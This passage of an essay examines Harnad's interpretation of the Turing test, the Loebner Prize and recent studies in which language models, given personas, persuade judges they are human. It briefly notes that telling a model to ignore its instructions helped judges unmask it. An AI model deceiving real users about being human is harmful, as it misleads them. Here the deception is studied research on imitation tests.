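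The 1952 discussion makes the 2014 version harder to defend. Turing replaces the single interrogator with a jury, whose members judge "quite a number of times" and sometimes face a real man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of them. This requirement is part of Turing's description of the test, not a prediction. He adds that the jurors should not be experts on machines, which is hard to reconcile with Harnad's demand that the machine be indistinguishable to anyone at all.

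Yet the same discussion also offers Harnad some support. Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered at least a hundred years. Two years earlier he had allowed only fifty years for the 70 per cent figure, so he probably saw that figure as a step towards something harder.

### What Turing meant and what he should have meant

In 2001 Harnad tried to set aside questions about Turing's intentions. He opened *Minds, Machines and Turing* with the "intentional fallacy", the literary critic William Wimsatt's name for the mistake of treating an author's intentions as the final authority on what a text means. Harnad's subject was what Turing's argument implies for research, not what Turing "may or may not have actually thought or intended". If anyone produced evidence that Turing had meant something else, Harnad would answer with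 the last line of a philosophical dialogue, in which one speaker tells another, who is still unconvinced, that he ought to be convinced.

This is a reasonable way to defend a reconstruction, but Harnad doesn't keep to it. Later in the same paper he says it is "obvious" that Turing intends the pen-pal test as a serious, long-term criterion, and in the 2014 post he is emphatic about what Turing never intended.

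In 2025 Harnad told his students, on *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that Turing must have had lifelong indistinguishability in mind. A shorter test, he argued, would be trivial, and whether we called a machine that passed it a thinker would be only "of sociological interest". He tagged this "Stevan Says", the label he uses for his own opinions. A student asked why Turing didn't say so if that was what he meant, when the rest of the paper seems so deliberate. Harnad's reply restated the choice between a short-term trick and a branch of science, but did not explain why Turing hadn't said so.

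The argument from triviality assumes what it needs to prove, that Turing wanted to explain thinking. A short test would be trivial for that purpose, because passing for five minutes would reveal little about how people think. But his friend Gandy remembered his purpose as persuading readers in 1950 that computers could do more than arithmetic, and a short test would have mattered a great deal for that. Most of them had never seen a computer, and one that could chat convincingly for five minutes would have astonished them.

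In the commentary, Harnad also often calls Turing's proposal an operational definition, summed up as "thinking is as thinking does". Copeland's reading is better supported here. Turing calls the game a criterion, and he admits that a machine might think and still lose, which would be impossible if winning were the definition of thinking. In 1952 Turing said that he did not want to give a definition, and that if he had to, he could say only that thinking was a sort of buzzing inside his head.

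### Rival readings

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot makes the observer's reaction part of what intelligence is, which Harnad refuses to do. In *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013) she starts from a section of the 1948 report in which Turing calls intelligence an emotional concept. He writes that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One man may think an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine is intelligent if it would appear so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. The game also guards against people's readiness to see minds everywhere, because the interrogator compares the machine with a human being and tries not to be fooled.

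This accounts for Turing's choice of an average interrogator in 1950 and an inexpert jury in 1952, both of which Harnad has to explain away. It also creates a difficulty for Harnad, because he wants the builders to understand their machine completely, and if Turing was right in 1948, they will be the people least tempted to call it intelligent.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport took a related view in January 2026, holding that what counts is whether we take a system to be intelligent. Harnad's answer to such views is in his reply to a student who had mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He wrote that the question for cognitive science is not whether people are willing to call what these programs do "thinking", but "whether they are really thinking". This is a fair statement of what Harnad wants to know but a weaker reading of Turing, who considered the original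 question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and expected educated people to change how they talked.

Bernardo Gonçalves, who studies the history and philosophy of computing, reads the paper as part of the arguments Turing was having in 1949. He thinks Turing offered several imitation tests as thought experiments aimed at particular opponents. Jefferson, for instance, had suggested that sex hormones cause the differences in how men and women behave. According to Gonçalves, the game in which a man passes for a woman was part of Turing's answer. If a man can learn to write as a woman would, at least that much of the behaviour does not require her hormones. Gonçalves's reading explains why the details of the test vary between statements, and it makes Harnad's search for the one criterion Turing really intended look misguided. It fits less easily with Turing's talk of waiting until the end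 of the century and then "doing the experiment described".

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford largely agree with Harnad about the history but reject his reconstruction. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they credit Turing with trying to create a science of the mind, but argue that this science should now give up the goal he set for it. They complain that the test's outcome depends heavily on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. They also think AI would do better to build machines that extend human abilities than machines that pass for people.

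Harnad can accept the advice about AI, since he too thinks AI needs only useful tools. He answers the complaint about weak judges by requiring that the machine pass with any judge, for a lifetime. The remaining objection is that an imitation of a person has to include a person's limitations. Reproducing these is plainly a waste of effort in a tool, but much less so in a theory of how people think. For example, the wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue, 105621, is what you get if you forget to carry a one into the hundreds column. Anyone who claims to have explained how people add should be able to say why they make this mistake, even though nobody wants a calculator that makes it.

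## Why does Harnad reject chatbot contests and the results of language models?

Hugh Loebner founded an annual prize for the most human-like computer program, and the first competition took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. Harnad dismissed it the following year and has dismissed such results ever since, though not always for the same reason. The reason he now gives for rejecting language models is harder to defend than the one he gave in 1992.

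### Boston, 1991

Shieber refereed the first contest and describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The prize committee knew that no program of the time could survive an open conversation, so it restricted the test. Each program and each hidden human discussed a single topic, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that required little more than the ability to type. Some of the rented computers failed, so only two of the four planned human players took part, alongside six programs. The failures also delayed the contest, which shortened each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight players from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for computers and those they took for people.

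The two humans ranked highest. Joseph Weintraub won the $1,500 prize with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", which five of the ten judges classed as human. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a program for a human 8 times out of a possible 60. Three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about him.

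Weintraub's program often repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns switched, as Joseph Weizenbaum's 1965 chatbot ELIZA had done. When the result made no sense, judges took it for whimsy.

Harnad called the competition "trivial from a scientific standpoint" and wrote that "how well one can fool someone is not a measure of scientific progress". The Boston result supports him more than he seems to have noticed. Turing's forecast for the year 2000 implied that judges would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Weintraub's program fooled half the Boston judges nine years before that date, with a trick that was 26 years old. The comparison is rough, because these judges were sorting eight players and had to stick to the topic, but it shows how little an error rate reveals about what a machine can do.

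Shieber's objections are different. He could find no scientific purpose for the contest, and he thought that restricting the topic made the rules incoherent without making the task any simpler. For example, the referees worried about whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was a question about Washington. He also thought that an annual prize for something far beyond current technology would reward the wrong work. He imagines a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492, which a man with springs on his shoes wins in the first year. The next round is only a year away, so everybody builds bigger springs and nobody invents the aerofoil. Harnad uses planes that can only jump to argue that partial success doesn't count, while Shieber explains why the contest would keep producing it. Weintraub did win again in 1992 with the same strategy.

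Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, tried to save the contest by proposing that programs first pass some serious exercises, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Loebner refused and Dennett resigned. Dennett recalled this in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2*, where he said, "Don't expect aeronautical engineers to be interested in high-jump competitions."

### Loebner asks what is wrong

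In March 2001 a reporter asked Harnad about a program called Hal, which its makers said had passed an "infant Turing test" by conversing like an 18-month-old. Harnad replied that there is no infant test, just as there is no worm test or dog test. He thought Hal was worth reporting as an early toy model, though it would need a body. He added that 18-month-olds are not that good at writing letters. In a second note, he told the reporter that the principle behind Loebner's prize was flawed, "though the flaw is probably partly Turing's fault".

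Loebner saw this and wrote to Harnad the next day. He agreed with Harnad about a good deal. He believed that Turing had intended a more general test, and he had argued for including robotics but "got nowhere" with his committee. After the committee resigned, he announced that the winning program would have to deal with sounds and pictures. AI enthusiasts online objected so strongly that he did not have the strength to insist on robots as well. He asked Harnad to tell him about any flaws in the contest beyond those of the Turing test itself.

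Harnad answered on 31 March. Sound and pictures were a good idea, he wrote, but the candidate should also be able to act on things in the world, and it might need that ability even to pass the written test. People had protested because a program for one evening's chat is much easier to write than a robot is to design. He thought that limiting the test to a single evening was at least as serious a flaw as limiting it to text. He called Turing's forecast "downright silly" and said that the test is not about fooling 70 per cent of the people. (He had the figure the wrong way round: it should be 30.)

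Loebner was not persuaded. In *Letters*, a later reply to Salon, he asked how his contest still differed from the exercise Turing had described, now that the rule about topics was gone. The question is fair, because Turing's 1952 version had a jury of non-experts who would judge several times, and Loebner's contest was close to that. But the contest lacked the purpose that Harnad finds in the test, so Harnad was objecting to Turing's description as much as to Loebner's prize.

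The contest continued for almost twenty years after the argument. Loebner had set aside $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person and $100,000 for one that could also handle pictures and sound, but nobody won either. The 2018 competition was the last to use the traditional format. In 2019, members of the public in Swansea chatted with seventeen programs, knowing that they were programs, and voted for their favourites. The prize was defunct by 2020, shortly before chatbots became good enough to compete for the larger sums.

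### A boy from Ukraine

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and about a third of 30 judges took it for a person after five minutes. Its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge could be put down to the boy's age and nationality, much as nonsense had passed for whimsy in Boston.

Harnad (2014), in *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, agreed that programs could now fool 30 per cent of people for five minutes, but he thought this was as meaningless as when Turing predicted it. His better argument was that nearly all of the research is getting a machine to do what people can do. Whether anybody can tell the machine from a person becomes relevant only in the "endgame", once it has those capacities. Eugene's makers had tried to make their program pass for a person without first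 giving it those capacities.

### Language models in the three-party test

The next results were harder to dismiss. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report two experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, one with 126 students in San Diego and the other with 158 people recruited online. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. Some models received only a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human, while others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To address the concern that five minutes was too short, which early readers may have raised, the two researchers ran a third experiment with 205 people and fifteen-minute conversations.

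| Machine | Length of conversation | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
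| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Turing forecast that judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. They were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so his forecast has come true, about 25 years late. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, missed the 70 per cent mark by only seven points.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, but this does not show that it was indistinguishable from a person. Judges who could not tell the players apart would be guessing, and would choose the machine in about half the games. Someone who knew only which player the judge had chosen could pick the other one and find the human in 73 games out of 100. The judges were evidently responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

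Jones and Bergen anticipate this objection and answer that real people also vary in how human they seem, so one person might beat another just as often. This is a good answer, because Harnad asks only that the machine pass for a normal person, and some normal people are unusually convincing. But if a win rate of 73 per cent can be compatible with passing, and Weintraub's 50 per cent can be nowhere near passing, then win rates cannot settle whether a machine has a person's capacities, as Harnad has been saying since he called such percentages numerology.

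With a newer model, judges' verdicts have come closer to an even split between right and wrong. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They had the model write its own persona. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and 3 were too uncertain to count. The games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, although each judge asked only about five questions. The researchers count this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. But with only 33 firm verdicts, the judges' underlying accuracy could plausibly be from about 35 to 69 per cent, and a smaller experiment is easier to pass under this rule.

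The judges' mistakes bear more directly on Harnad's ideas. If verbal ability depends on having senses and a body, questions about the physical world should expose a machine that has neither. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about both. In Finland, judgements based on a player's access to its surroundings were right half the time, though there were only fourteen. Segersven and Henttonen mention some evidence on the other side, from an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. The judges in San Diego and online did best when they typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions. When Shieber asked Weintraub how to unmask his program in 1991, Weintraub also suggested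 typing gibberish, but the rules forbade it.

### Is it cheating?

Harnad largely concedes that language models perform well enough, but he objects to how they do it. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, writes that they pass T2 "by cheating", using a "superhuman database" of text. He calls this store of books, articles, websites and chats the "Big Gulp". He could instead have answered these results as he answered Eugene Goostman, since the tests lasted fifteen minutes rather than a lifetime and the models did much worse without a persona that somebody had chosen for them.

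The charge rests on his account of how people learn words. A child learns some categories directly, by trial and error, such as which things are safe to eat or which ones roll. Once she has names for enough of these, she can learn other words from definitions. If she knows "horse" and "stripes", you can tell her what a zebra is before she has seen one. Harnad and his colleagues have analysed dictionaries to find the smallest set of words from which all the rest could be learned through definitions, and he thinks it may be as few as a thousand. A language model has not learned even these words directly, so on his account it cannot learn any others from definitions. It reproduces patterns in what people with bodies have written. You can still learn a new word from it, as you can from a dictionary, because only the learner has to know what the words in the definition stand for.

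This may well be right about grounding, but "cheating" is an odd word for it. T2 is a test of performance only. Harnad's pen-pal argument considers nothing about the pen-pal except what he writes, so it is hard to see how the source of the writing could disqualify him. We object to a student taking crib notes into an exam because she won't have them later, when somebody needs her to know the subject. A language model keeps the results of its training for as long as it runs, so it would have them throughout a lifelong test.

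Harnad has not settled whether cheating means that language models fail the test. In one reply on *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he says that they pass T2 by cheating. When a student asked whether they had then truly passed, he answered that if they are cheating, "they do not pass the TT". On *2b. Harnad, S. (2008) The Annotation Game*, he recommends ChatGPT to anyone who wants to know what T2 capacity is like, "even though it's cheating". He also denies that the models merely parrot their text, saying that they recombine it, as we do.

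The best defence of the charge comes from what he wants the test for. In the December post, he says that the models have crib notes "instead of a causal model of cognitive and linguistic capacity". Saying that people learn to talk about snow by absorbing what millions of others have written about it doesn't explain the ability, because it leaves out how anybody was first able to talk about snow. A mechanism that needs this much text is a poor candidate for the one in a child's head, however well it performs.

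This defence works, but it narrows the charge of cheating. It gives cognitive scientists a reason to reject language models as explanations of human ability, but no reason to deny that a machine pen-pal has a mind. Harnad relies on Searle's Chinese Room for that. He tells his students that a program that had never seen the Big Gulp would not be cheating, but that Searle's argument would still show that it did not understand. Engineers could test the charge by training a model on no more words than a child hears. If it could still converse competently, Harnad would have to withdraw the charge.

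Some evidence suggests that the models do more than consult notes. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced the meaningful words in passages with nonsense and found that language models could often recover what the passages had said. The passages were new, so the models could not simply look up the answer. An announcement on Harnad's weblog for Lupyan's talk of the same title describes pattern matching as the "key ingredient" of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also rely on patterns in everyday reasoning about causes, because abstract models seldom suit such open-ended problems.

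If that is right, a language model could explain part of how people think, which is more than crib notes could do. But the question of grounding would remain unanswered. A model that turns nonsense words back into English has connected words to other words, like someone learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. It also learned the patterns from people who could see what they were talking about.

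### Flowers and photographs

Harnad's old example was that asking a computer pen-pal the colour of a flower enclosed with a letter would expose it. In 2008 he used family photographs in the same way. As late as autumn 2025 he told a student on *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that you could not feed an image to a computer that passes T2, because "that would require a sensorimotor robot".

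Current models accept photographs. If you send one a picture of the flower, it will usually tell you the colour, and it can discuss your aunt's hat too. Harnad might answer that a machine with a camera is no longer just a computer, but here the camera is yours. The model receives a file of numbers and processes it by computation, as it does text. So the example of photographs no longer shows that a pen-pal needs a body. Because the model only computes, the Chinese Room argument also applies to it. Searle could work through the numbers by hand and report the flower's colour without ever seeing the picture or knowing anything about the flower.

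A model that accepts pictures can still misread them. In the reply about images, Harnad also referred the student to an exchange on his weblog in which a language model struggled with a geometric diagram.

A lifetime of letters would give such weaknesses plenty of chances to show. If a model answered 97 per cent of questions about photographs correctly, and its mistakes were independent of each other, it would have only about a one in five chance of answering 50 such questions without an error. People make mistakes too, so one error would not necessarily reveal the machine, but if a pen-pal kept miscounting the children in your photographs, you would eventually wonder whether you were writing to a person. The model would also need somebody to open the envelope if you posted it a real flower.
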